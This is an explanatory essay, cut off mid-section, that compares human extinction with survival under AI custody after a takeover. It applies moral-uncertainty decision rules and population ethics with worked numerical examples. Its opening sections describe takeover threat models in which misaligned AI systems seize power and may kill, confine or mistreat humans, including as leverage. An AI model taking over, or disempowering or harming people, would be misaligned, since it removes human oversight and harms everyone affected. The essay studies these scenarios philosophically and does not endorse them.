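# Ranking human survival under AI custody against extinction under moral uncertainty

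## What is being compared, and why do moral theories disagree about it?

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems seize power over the world from humans. They might then kill everyone, or they might leave people alive with no say over what happens next. Survival looks like the better outcome because most people would rather live than die. Moral theories differ on how much better it is, though, and some rank it below extinction if the survivors' descendants would live badly. Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is right. Philosophers have proposed several rules for making decisions under moral uncertainty, and these rules sometimes lead to different choices.

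No published paper appears to apply those rules to survival under AI control, so the applications here are new. The closest work, Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, applies one of the rules to an action that makes people alive now slightly better off but raises the risk of extinction. In that case humanity either survives or goes extinct, whereas after an AI takeover it could also survive without being in charge.

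### Human control, extinction and custody

*Human control* means that there is no takeover and humanity stays in charge of its future. That future may not be good. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) describe an authoritarian leader who uses superintelligent AI to dominate the world and crush every rival ideology. A human controls that world, at least until the leader hands power to an AI successor.

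The essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines a takeover as misaligned AIs, which go badly against their developers' intentions, seizing effectively all power other than through trades with humans that they mostly honour. It defines *extinction* as every human dying because of the takeover within 300 years of it. People who agree to become uploads (digital copies of their minds running on computers) count as survivors, while anyone the AIs rewire into a very different person without informed consent counts as dead. For simplicity, extinction below means that everyone dies at once.

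*Custody* means that humans survive the takeover but permanently lose control over their future. An AI ruler could copy itself, would not age and could watch every part of society, so Greaves and MacAskill think its rule might persist for as long as civilisation does.

Writers on AI risk often put custody and extinction in one category. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently destroy most of its potential. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the chance of avoiding any such catastrophe. Custody would normally count as one, as a "flawed realisation". The rule therefore treats even comfortable custody as the same kind of failure as extinction, and it doesn't help anyone rank the two.

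### What custody might be like

The adjective "disempowered" covers very different lives. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates three things that people could lose:

- Under *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things that they would not otherwise do.
- Under *incapacitation*, people can no longer build decent day-to-day lives, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful activity.
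- Under *disenfranchisement*, humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation.

Custody always involves disenfranchisement, but it can involve little incapacitation. How good or bad it is for the people in it depends mainly on how much they are incapacitated. Bales points out that an AI could protect itself from humans by keeping them away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do, and could get them to work by paying wages.

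*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises futures imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark. Three of them show how widely human lives could vary after humans lose control. In the "protector god" future, an AI works to maximise human happiness and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In the "benevolent dictator" future, everyone knows that an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve. In the "zookeeper" future, an AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

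The physical setting could vary as much. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives rough estimates of the share of the AIs' eventually reachable resources needed to keep humans alive. Leaving the Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth. Keeping people in a shelter while industry destroyed the biosphere would take less than that, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared about humans only slightly might therefore settle for the shelter or uploads.

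The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that custody would be pleasant. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something valuable out of them. A technologically mature AI would have nothing to get out of humans, so it would have no practical reason to treat them badly, and giving them a high quality of life would take almost none of its resources. But according to the essay, humanity would receive only a sliver of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies, which would permanently limit how long human civilisation could last and how far any mind within it could develop.

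This argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that the AIs care at least a little about human welfare, which the essay admits. One commenter also replied that people would not choose what the AIs preserved, and that it might amount to storage space for a brain scan. Second, the argument covers only AIs that have no use for human beings. Bales describes a middle range of ability where AI systems could overpower people but would still gain from their labour or fear their resistance. An AI in that range with very ambitious goals might extract as much work as it could and punish even minor interference. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers active hostility unlikely, but raises the possibility that an AI might mistreat its captives to threaten another party that cares about them, and the result could be worse than death.

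Nobody knows which of these scenarios is most accurate, so the comparison needs at least two versions of custody, one in which people live fairly well and one in which later generations have lives worse than never existing.

### Axiology, credence and two views of value

An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and by how much. The amount matters here because a theory that only ranked custody above extinction would not be enough to decide whether to risk extinction for a chance of human control.

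The question here is only which outcome is better. An axiology, or theory of which outcomes are better, does not settle what anyone may do. Greaves and Ord distinguish the total view, a theory about good outcomes, from total utilitarianism, which adds that people ought to bring about the best outcome they can. Someone can accept the total view and still believe some acts are always wrong, however good the results. So if a theory ranks extinction above a miserable captivity, it does not follow that anyone may kill the captives or let a takeover turn lethal.

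A *credence* is the probability that a person gives to a claim, such as the claim that a moral theory is true. Someone might have a credence of 0.7 in one theory and 0.3 in another. Greaves and Ord give a good reason not to be certain about population axiology, the part of ethics that compares outcomes with different people in them. Derek Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any world of very happy people, there is a better world in which far more people have lives barely worth living. Later theorems showed that every theory that avoids this conclusion has some other unwelcome consequence, so full confidence in any one theory is hard to defend.

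Two views carry most of the argument. On the *total view*, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. If |X| is the number of people in outcome X and X̄ is their average well-being, the value is

V(X) = X̄ × |X|.

The *person-affecting view* takes several forms. The one at issue here is presentism, on which only people who already exist when the choice is made count (people who have died count too, but their lives are the same in every outcome, so they drop out). If P is the group of people in X who already exist, the value is

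V(X) = P̄ × |P|.

Greaves and Ord quote a slogan by the philosopher Jan Narveson for the intuition behind such views: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The total view counts improving ten future lives as ten times as good as improving one present life by the same amount, while presentism counts it as no gain at all. Necessitarianism, a close relative of presentism, counts only people who will exist whatever one chooses. When extinction is among the options, only people already alive exist in every outcome, so presentism and necessitarianism assign the same values.

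Philosophers who write about the ethics of extinction divide the field into three families of views. All three usually accept that a violent extinction would be terrible for the people who died in it, and they differ over what comes afterwards:

- On *equivalence views*, the badness of extinction is exactly the badness of dying out, meaning the suffering and the lives cut short. If everyone freely chose not to have children, nothing bad would have happened.
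- On *further-loss views*, the absence of later generations is an extra loss, and perhaps a much larger one. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the gap between the two wars far greater than the gap between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys the rest of human history.
- On *pro-extinctionist views*, a world without humans would be better than one in which humanity continues, for instance because life contains so much suffering. Most holders of these views still condemn killing anyone to get there.

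Presentism is an equivalence view, which means it holds that extinction is bad only because of how it happens. The total view is a further-loss view if future people would have good lives, because it also counts the loss of those lives. Custody complicates the comparison because humanity continues under it but may not have a future worth having.

### The running example

The example below assigns numbers to these outcomes. The numbers are illustrative because nobody can measure how good a captive's life would be, and they are round so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

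One unit of value is one good human life. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and a life below zero is worse for that person than no life. Each of the eight billion people alive today counts as one unit if they live out their remaining years under human control. Extinction has the value 0, so the value of any other outcome is how much better or worse it is than extinction.

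Under human control, the value on the person-affecting view is 8 × 10⁹, which comes entirely from the present population of eight billion. For the total view, the example uses a figure from Bostrom's paper on existential risk. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time and it stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call 10¹⁶ a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. Adding the present population barely changes that total.

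In custody, everyone now alive survives but lives at half the level of a good life, which gives 8 × 10⁹ × 0.5 = 4 × 10⁹. Eight billion people then live in each of the next 10,000 centuries, or 8 × 10¹³ people in total. This duration follows an estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use for a humanity that stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. In *good custody*, these descendants also live at 0.5, adding 4 × 10¹³. In *bad custody*, they live at −0.1, slightly worse than not living, subtracting 8 × 10¹².

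| Outcome | Person-affecting view | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | 8 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ |
| Good custody | 4 × 10⁹ | about 4 × 10¹³ |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Bad custody | 4 × 10⁹ | about −8 × 10¹² |

Good custody is better than extinction on both views, but they differ on how far it falls short of human control. On the person-affecting view, it has half the value of human control, so a takeover that spared everyone would be a partial loss. On the total view, it has 0.4% of that value, so the same takeover would lose almost everything worth having. This applies Parfit's reasoning about the two wars to a case in which nobody dies.

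The two views disagree about bad custody. On the person-affecting view, it is worth 4 × 10⁹, the same as good custody, because the two differ only in the lives of people who do not exist yet. On the total view, it is worth about eight trillion units less than extinction. In this one case the total view, like pro-extinctionism, ranks extinction above survival, but only because of how the captives would live.

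The theories can split even if conditions in captivity are only slightly bad. On the total view, the survivors' own lives add 4 × 10⁹, and there are 8 × 10¹³ descendants, so custody ranks below extinction once the descendants' average level drops below −0.00005. With that many descendants, the total view's ranking in effect depends only on whether the average life in captivity would be worth living. Duration also matters, because at an average level of −0.1, each century of eight billion people subtracts 8 × 10⁸, and five centuries cancel what the present generation gains by surviving. If captivity ended sooner, even bad custody would rank above extinction.

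Several of these assumptions are questionable, especially that custody lasts a thousandth as long as human control. If eight billion captives could live on Earth for the full billion years, good custody would come to 4 × 10¹⁶ on the total view, which is more than human control, because the calculation would allow eight times as many people in captivity as in freedom. But captivity may be shorter because, as Bales observes, humans who lose influence over civilisation also lose the protection of having decisions made by people who care whether humanity survives. The figure of 10¹⁶ for human control may also be far too low, since it leaves out settlement beyond Earth and digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ expected future beings as their main estimate. With that figure, good custody would have less than a ten-billionth of the value of human control.

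The person-affecting column is also simplified because it leaves out life extension. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which considers only the interests of existing people, puts their average remaining life at about 40 years and supposes that medicine developed with superintelligence could raise it to around 1,400. If human control brought such medicine and custody did not, human control would be worth about 35 times as much to present people as the table shows, and custody would look like a poor substitute even to a presentist. The example also leaves out any value in the AIs' own lives, theories on which only bad lives matter, and theories on which a life must be more than barely good to add value. Any of these omissions could change the numbers substantially.

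Both columns of the table are in lives, which makes each theory's ranking easy to read. But using the same unit does not show that a life carries the same weight in both theories.

### Three choices

Three decisions bring out what the numbers imply.

Nobody is likely to face a clear-cut choice between human survival under AI custody and extinction, but people who design or train AI systems might influence which of the two a failure would lead to. The two views agree when custody is good, but when it is bad, someone who is unsure between them needs a rule for weighing eight billion half-good lives against trillions of slightly bad ones.

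A government might have to choose between surrendering to an AI system, which would guarantee custody, and fighting it, which would bring human control with probability *p* and extinction with probability 1 − *p*. If each view compares expected values, the person-affecting view favours fighting over good custody when *p* is above 0.5, because it values human control at 8 × 10⁹ and good custody at 4 × 10⁹. The total view favours fighting when *p* is above 0.004. The two views therefore favour opposite choices whenever the chance of victory is between 0.4% and 50%, although both rank human control first and extinction last. If surrender would bring bad custody, the person-affecting threshold stays at 0.5, but the total view favours fighting however slim the chance of victory.

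**Preventing takeover or surviving it.** A fixed amount of money and talent could go towards making an AI takeover less likely, or towards making humans more likely to survive one, for example by getting AI systems to care at least slightly about human survival. Which is better depends partly on how likely a takeover is to kill everyone, which *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses is around 25%. It also depends on whether the work that keeps people alive would make their captivity good, because on the total view saving humanity for bad custody would do harm.

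## What follows if we maximise expected choiceworthiness?

Someone who is unsure which of the two views is right could treat the choice like any other bet and weight what is at stake on each view by the probability that the view is true. Philosophers call this *maximising expected choiceworthiness* (MEC). *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes it as the most popular decision procedure in the literature on moral uncertainty, but defends a rival.

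The *choiceworthiness* of an option on a given theory is the strength of the reasons that the theory gives for choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is its average choiceworthiness across theories, with each theory weighted by one's credence in it:

EC(A) = P(T₁) × c₁(A) + P(T₂) × c₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × cₙ(A)

Here P(T₁) is the credence in the first theory, and c₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A if that theory is true. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

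*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner who wants to donate the money to the morally best recipient. On an impartial theory, a malaria charity scores 1,000 and the winner's family scores 10. On a theory that gives relatives priority, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The winner has credence 0.4 in the impartial theory and 0.6 in the other. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. Maximising expected choiceworthiness therefore favours the charity, even though the winner thinks the family probably has the stronger claim. This is because giving to the family would be a very large mistake if the impartial theory is true, while giving to the charity would be only a small one if the other theory is true.

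Custody and extinction are outcomes, so the choiceworthiness of each is its value. Greaves and Ord use the term *effective axiology* for the ranking a person gets by averaging over axiologies.

### The case for treating moral uncertainty like other uncertainty

Expected utility theory is the standard account of decisions under uncertainty about facts. It holds that people should weight the value of each possible result by its probability. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that moral uncertainty calls for the same treatment. People do not use a separate decision theory for claims about biology, and MacAskill and Ord think it would be arbitrary to use one for moral claims.

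One objection is that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary, so whether a moral theory is true is not a matter of chance the way a coin toss is. MacAskill and Ord reply that mathematical truths are necessary too. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should still have a credence of 0.1 that it is 7, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is.

They also describe a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that eating a person would be wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons, and she does not know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to do a great deal of research into the source of her doubt before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre. The same thing could happen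 with custody. A person who doubts that it matters whether an AI keeps humans as uploads may not know whether the doubt is about consciousness in computers or about what gives a life value.

Some philosophers think that people may reasonably be more averse to risk than expected utility theory allows. If they are right about uncertain facts, MacAskill and Ord would build the same aversion into decisions under moral uncertainty. They also restrict MEC to theories that assign quantities of choiceworthiness, and to cases where those quantities can be compared between theories.

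### Following one's favourite theory

A simpler rule, *My Favourite Theory*, is to act on the theory one thinks most likely to be true. The rule does not require comparing stakes between theories, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord concede in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) could count in its favour. But the size of the stakes then never affects the choice.

Suppose someone has 51% credence in the person-affecting view and 49% in the total view, and compares bad custody with extinction. My Favourite Theory ranks custody above extinction because, on the person-affecting view, custody is worth four billion good lives more. It gives no weight to the 49% chance that custody is worth eight trillion good lives less than extinction. MacAskill and Ord describe a case with the same credences, in which an act is slightly better on the likelier theory and gravely wrong on the other, and they call the act morally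 reckless.

The rule also produces sudden reversals. A person choosing between surrendering to good custody and fighting should require a 50% chance of victory before fighting, until their credence in the total view passes one half. The required chance then drops to 0.4%.

MacAskill and Ord's main objection is that the ranking depends on how we count theories. Someone might have 60% credence in the total view and 40% in the person-affecting view, so that the total view determines the ranking and extinction ranks above bad custody. They then learn that the total view has two versions, which differ over some detail of how to measure well-being, and give each 30%. The person-affecting view is now the favourite and the ranking reverses, although nothing relevant to custody has changed. MEC avoids this problem because two 30% credences in nearly identical values add up to about what the single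 60% credence contributed.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, propose counting two theories as one if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories differ. MacAskill and Ord reply that this would split most people's credence into very small shares. They imagine a woman with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. In the case she faces, every version of prioritarianism favours the same act and utilitarianism favours another. The versions still count separately because they differ in a few rare cases. Utilitarianism is therefore the theory she has most credence in, so under My Favourite Theory she should do something she is 98% sure is wrong.

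She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, a rule that MacAskill and Ord call My Favourite Option. This solves the problem of counting theories but still ignores stakes, and with three or more theories it can produce cyclical choices. MacAskill and Ord describe someone who swaps A for B, B for C, and C for a slightly worse version of A, because two of the three theories favour each swap. All three theories rank the worse version below the original.

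Neither rule can choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. In another of MacAskill and Ord's examples, a doctor has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The doctor is 50% confident that chimpanzee welfare counts as much as human welfare and 50% confident that it doesn't count at all. Giving the woman the whole vial would bring her to a welfare level of 50, giving it to the chimpanzee would bring the chimpanzee to 100, and splitting it would bring each to 49. The expected choiceworthiness is 50 for treating only the woman, 50 for treating only the chimpanzee and 73.5 for splitting the drug. A careful person would split it, even though this is certain to be slightly wrong because each theory ranks another option higher.

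### A criticism of the analogy

Kaczmarek and colleagues point to three differences between moral and factual uncertainty, though they say that these are not fatal to MEC.

People can measure the possible results of an ordinary gamble on one scale, such as dollars at a casino, but moral theories may not share a scale. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, goes further, arguing from a set of impossibility results that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on very minimal definitions of a moral theory. With only two theories that both assign numbers to outcomes, one can still calculate it after choosing a common unit, but the result is only as justified as that choice.

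Kaczmarek and colleagues also think that someone unsure between moral theories should look for the best compromise between them, whereas expected utility theory finds the best gamble. Their other objection is that MEC almost never recommends dividing resources. They imagine a donor with 60% credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good in a deworming programme as in a soup kitchen, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the donor gives *d* per cent of the money to deworming, expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8*d*, which is highest when all the money goes to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it more natural to split the money 60 to 40.

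The objection about splitting has little force against using MEC to rank custody and extinction, because humanity's fate can't be divided between the two. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that proportional splitting gives no guidance when the options are discrete. The objection matters more for deciding how to spend a budget for reducing AI risk, which can be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues' point about compromise is harder to dismiss, since people deciding whether to risk everyone's life might reasonably care whether the result is tolerable on every view they take seriously.

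Makins accepts the analogy with expected utility theory but thinks that MEC applies it badly. Expected utility theory works with a person's own preferences, whereas MEC uses the moral theories' own numbers, which suits only people who care only about morality. Makins would have people ask how much they would want each option if a given theory were true. The answers could change how bad custody ranks against extinction. Suppose that someone who imagined the total view to be true would still care only a thousandth as much about the captives' distant descendants as the total view implies. The trillions of bad lives would then subtract 8 × 10⁹ instead of 8 × 10¹², and putting extinction ahead would require a 50% credence in the total view, a thousand times more than under MEC. But many people would doubt that someone who cares so little about those lives is taking the total view seriously.

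### How the total view overpowers its rivals

Under MEC, a theory we have little credence in can decide a choice if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. Greaves and Ord call this *overpowering*, and they show that under MEC the total view tends to overpower its rivals in choices that affect how many people will ever live.

Their extinction-risk scenario has two options, Safe and Risky. Under Safe, the present generation keeps its current level of well-being and future generations follow. Under Risky, the present generation is slightly better off, but there is a small added chance that no later generation will exist. Let *g* be the present generation's total gain from Risky, *r* the added probability of extinction, and *F* the total well-being of the future people who would otherwise live.

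- On the total view, Safe is better than Risky by *r* × *F* − *g*.
- On the person-affecting view, Risky is better than Safe by *g*.

Suppose that the possible future population grows without limit while its average well-being stays the same. Then *F* also grows without limit, and so does the amount by which Safe is better on the total view. On the person-affecting view the difference is still *g*, because it doesn't depend on future people. The other rivals that Greaves and Ord consider also have bounded stakes. On the average view, an outcome is as good as the average life in it, and adding people cannot raise the average above the best life. On variable value views, each extra person adds less value than the one before, so the total value added by population size approaches a ceiling.

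A person with credence *c* in the total view and 1 − *c* in the person-affecting view should therefore choose Safe when *c* × (*r* × *F* − *g*) is greater than (1 − *c*) × *g*, which simplifies to

*c* > *g* / (*r* × *F*).

As *F* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. However small the credence in the total view, that view determines the choice once the population is large enough. This holds for any way of matching the two scales that does not change with population size.

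Greaves and Ord then ask whether real populations are large enough. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, or 10,000 centuries, with seven billion people in each century, which makes 7 × 10¹³ future lives. Each person alive today would give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being, a total loss equivalent to seven million lives. This sacrifice would cut the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000, saving 700 million future lives in expectation. On the total view, making the sacrifice is better by 700 million minus seven million, or 693 million lives. On the person-affecting view, it is worse by seven million. The gain on the first view is 99 times the loss on the second, so if these are the only two views considered, a credence in the total view of just over 1% is enough to justify the sacrifice.

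Settling space would raise the stakes much further. Greaves and Ord suppose that the present generation could start a wave of settlement by accepting a 10% lower quality of life for a century. Humanity would reach 100,000 planets, each with a tenth of Earth's population living half as well for 200,000 years. The total view would then favour settlement 100 million times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposed it.

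Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had already estimated how large the total could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, holds about 10¹³ stars, and if ten billion people could live around each of them, every second of delay in settling it would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If the people were computer simulations, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. But Bostrom advises utilitarians who accept the total view to put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would sacrifice a small fraction of the whole, and Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth an even longer delay.

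The result depends on the person-affecting stakes being small, and Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that they are. If extinction only cut about 40 years from each life, he thinks preventing it would be very important on a person-affecting view but would compete with other human tragedies. If some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology, they could live for perhaps billions of subjective years, and even a 1% chance of that could be worth an astronomical amount to them. The person-affecting stakes would then be enormous too, and the total view would outweigh them much less easily.

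Greaves and Ord compare extinction with a long human future and do not consider custody. Extinction in their model does not harm the present generation, because it only means that no one comes afterwards, whereas extinction caused by an AI takeover would kill everyone alive. Most importantly, they assume that future people would live better than people do now, so *F* is positive and the total view favours survival. Custody might last just as long, but with a negative *F*.

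### MEC in the running example

Applying MEC to the running example requires a common unit of value for the two views. On both views, improving an existing life is good, but they differ on whether future lives count at all. Greaves and Ord therefore find it natural to give a unit of well-being in an existing person's life the same value on both, and the calculations below do the same. Other scales can give different results.

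With that unit, both views count the present generation's lives in full, so the expected value of an outcome is the value of those lives plus the credence in the total view times the value of later lives.

Good custody is better than extinction at any credences, because the present generation adds 4 × 10⁹ and its descendants add 4 × 10¹³ on the total view, both of which are positive. As confidence in the total view rises, the main reason for this ranking shifts from the eight billion people alive now to their descendants.

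**Bad custody or extinction.** The present generation still adds 4 × 10⁹, but the descendants subtract 8 × 10¹². These are equal in expectation when the credence in the total view is 4 × 10⁹ / 8 × 10¹², or 0.05%. Above that, extinction has the higher expected value. Greaves and Ord think that an honest inquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total view and closely related views, which is twenty times the threshold. Under MEC, nearly everyone who takes population ethics seriously should therefore rank this kind of custody below extinction, including people who are 99% sure that only the present generation matters.

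The threshold depends on how bad the descendants' lives are, so its exact value is not very informative by itself. The rows below vary only the descendants' average level and keep the present generation's gain fixed.

| Descendants' average level | Their total on the total view | Credence in the total view above which extinction ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | −8 × 10¹⁰ | 5% |
| −0.01 | −8 × 10¹¹ | 0.5% |
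| −0.1 (bad custody) | −8 × 10¹² | 0.05% |
| −1 | −8 × 10¹³ | 0.005% |

A government may have to choose between surrendering, which would secure good custody, and fighting for human control. At 10% credence in the total view, the expected value of human control is about 10¹⁵, almost all of it from the 10% weight on 10¹⁶ future lives. The expected value of good custody is about 4 × 10¹². The government should therefore fight if its chance of victory is above about 0.4%. On the person-affecting view alone, the chance would have to be above 50%.

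Very little credence in the total view is enough to bring the required chance down:

| Credence in the total view | Chance of victory needed to give up good custody |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.4% |

Raising credence in the total view above about 1% makes almost no difference, because the total view already supplies nearly all of the value on both sides. If human control were worth 10²⁴ lives, the main estimate Greaves and MacAskill use, the required chance at 10% credence would fall to about one in 25 billion.

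Results like this make Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer compromise. A person with 90% credence in the person-affecting view who fights at a 0.5% chance of victory accepts a 99.5% chance that everyone dies. On that view, fighting has only 1% of the value of surrender, yet MEC favours it. Two of the same philosophers, Kaczmarek and Lloyd, also object in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options* that MEC restricts freedom of choice, because it singles out one option as appropriate except in exact ties. Many people believe that great sacrifices for others are permitted but not required. A generation that gave up a tolerable life in custody for a slim chance of a vast human future would be making such a sacrifice, but MEC, applied only to the value of outcomes, does not permit it to decline.

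Life extension may narrow the gap between the two views in practice. If human control brought medicine that made people's remaining lives 35 times as long and custody did not, someone certain of the person-affecting view would choose to fight if the chance of victory were above 1.4%.

### Why the total view does not by itself favour extinction

A small credence in the total view is enough to put extinction ahead of bad custody, but it also strengthens the case for good custody. At 0.05% credence, where extinction and bad custody rank equally, the descendants add 2 × 10¹⁰ to good custody, five times what the present generation adds. At 10% credence, the descendants add 4 × 10¹² to good custody and subtract 8 × 10¹¹ from bad custody, while the present generation adds 4 × 10⁹ to each. The total view brings large values into the calculation, and whether they favour custody or extinction depends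 on whether the descendants' welfare is above or below zero.

Once credence in the total view is above a few per cent, disagreement about the probability of a good life in custody therefore matters more than disagreement about the two theories. Suppose a person with 10% credence in the total view expects custody but cannot tell whether it will be good or bad. With the running example's figures, custody is better than extinction unless the probability that it will be bad is above about 83%. The break-even point is that high because the good lives are five times as far above zero as the bad ones are below it. If the bad lives were at −0.5 instead of −0.1, the break-even point would be about 50%.

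## Can the stakes of different theories be put on one scale?

The thresholds for maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) depend on the assumption that a unit of well-being in the life of someone already alive has the same value on the total view as on the person-affecting view. Other assumptions change the thresholds greatly. MEC needs some assumption of this kind because it adds up values from different theories, which makes sense only if they are in the same unit.

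Greaves and Ord show the problem with two small populations. Population A has four people with an average well-being of 50, which makes a total of 200. Population B has 16 people with an average of 25, a total of 400. Someone with credence ½ in the average view and ½ in the total view might simply plug in these numbers:

EC(B) − EC(A) = ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5

So B ranks higher. But the average view doesn't determine the size of its own unit. We can multiply all its values by a million without changing its ranking of outcomes or the ratios of the differences between them. The sum is then ½ × (−25 million) + ½ × 200, or about −12.5 million, so A ranks higher, even though the person's moral beliefs are the same in both calculations.

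The running example has the same gap in it. Let *k* be the number of person-affecting units that one unit on the total view is worth. Bad custody is better than extinction by 4 × 10⁹ on the person-affecting view and worse by about 8 × 10¹² on the total view. For someone with credence *c* in the total view, extinction has the higher expected value when

*c* × *k* × 8 × 10¹² > (1 − *c*) × 4 × 10⁹,

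which simplifies to *c* > 1 / (1 + 2,000*k*). The threshold therefore depends entirely on *k*.

### The case that no scale exists

Some philosophers deny that any value of *k* is the right one. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, traces their scepticism to the idea that an axiology only ranks options and contains no information about how its values compare with those of another axiology. He quotes Edward Gracely, who considered almost exactly the pair of views at issue here. Gracely asked whether a small loss on a person-affecting view matters more or less than a large loss of uncreated lives on the total view, and could not see how anyone could answer. Riedener also quotes John Broome, who thinks that averaging an amount of well-being with an amount of well-being per person would be like averaging a distance and a speed. Broome's objection concerns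 the total and average views, and it has less force against the running example, where both views add up well-being and differ only over whose well-being they include.

A more general argument starts from utility theory. If someone's preferences satisfy a few conditions set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, numbers can represent the relative strength of those preferences, but the unit is arbitrary. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of Alice and Bob, whose utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that her preference between coffee and tea is twice as strong as his between beer and vodka. Sceptics think the same is true of comparisons between moral theories.

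If the sceptics are right, expected value still ranks good custody above extinction, because both views do. It cannot rank bad custody against extinction, or settle whether to give up good custody and fight when the chance of victory is between 0.4% and 50%. Some sceptics fall back on My Favourite Theory. Riedener thinks this is a mistake, and asks us to imagine that lives of art and lives of philosophy cannot be compared in value. One lottery gives a 60% chance of good philosophy and a 40% chance of bad art, and another gives a 60% chance of bad philosophy and a 40% chance of good art. If the two goods are incomparable, the higher probability of philosophy is no reason to prefer the first lottery. Likewise, having more credence in one of two incomparable theories is no reason to follow it. A consistent sceptic should say that there is no ranking, or use a method that needs no common scale,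 such as a vote or a bargain between theories.

Riedener also argues that complete scepticism is too extreme to believe. Suppose someone has 99.9% credence in the ordinary total view and 0.1% in a version that counts only humans. They can either give a vast number of animals long, happy lives and one person a pinprick, or spare the person the pinprick and have all the animals live in agony. The two theories disagree, so if they were wholly incomparable, neither outcome would rank above the other under this person's uncertainty. But the outcome with the happy animals plainly should rank higher, so some comparisons must be possible. The argument doesn't establish which ones, or what *k* is for any pair.

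### Matching theories where they overlap

Greaves and Ord describe a *content-based* method, which looks for a set of choices where two theories agree about the relative size of every difference in value. The method gives both theories the same unit on that set, and each theory's own structure extends the unit to all other choices. For the total and person-affecting views, the set consists of every choice that affects only people already alive.

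The earlier thresholds for MEC depend on this match, which makes *k* equal to 1. Extinction then ranks above bad custody when credence in the total view exceeds 1 / 2,001, or 0.05%. At 10% credence, a 0.4% chance of victory is enough to justify giving up good custody.

The main objection is that distant theories may have no suitable overlap. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord test the method on utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which look close. Two people aged 16 will each live nine more years if they get a drug. Both theories count saving both people as twice as good as saving one, so it seems natural to match the theories on the value of saving one. Suppose the prioritarian measures a life by the square root of its length. Saving one person is then worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian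 ones. If the two people are 64 instead, saving one is worth √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones. Agreement on proportions in one set of cases therefore isn't enough to fix a unit if another set gives a different one.

The average and total views have a similar problem. If we set their stakes equal in a world of one person, the total view outweighs the average view in nearly every real choice about population, because adding a life to a world of billions barely changes the average. The average view outweighs the total view in nearly every choice if we instead set their stakes equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

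### Giving each theory equal influence

*Structural* methods use only the pattern of the theories' values, not what the theories are about. The simplest is range normalisation, which Ted Lockhart proposed as a principle of fair competition between theories. It treats each theory's best option as equally good and each theory's worst option as equally bad.

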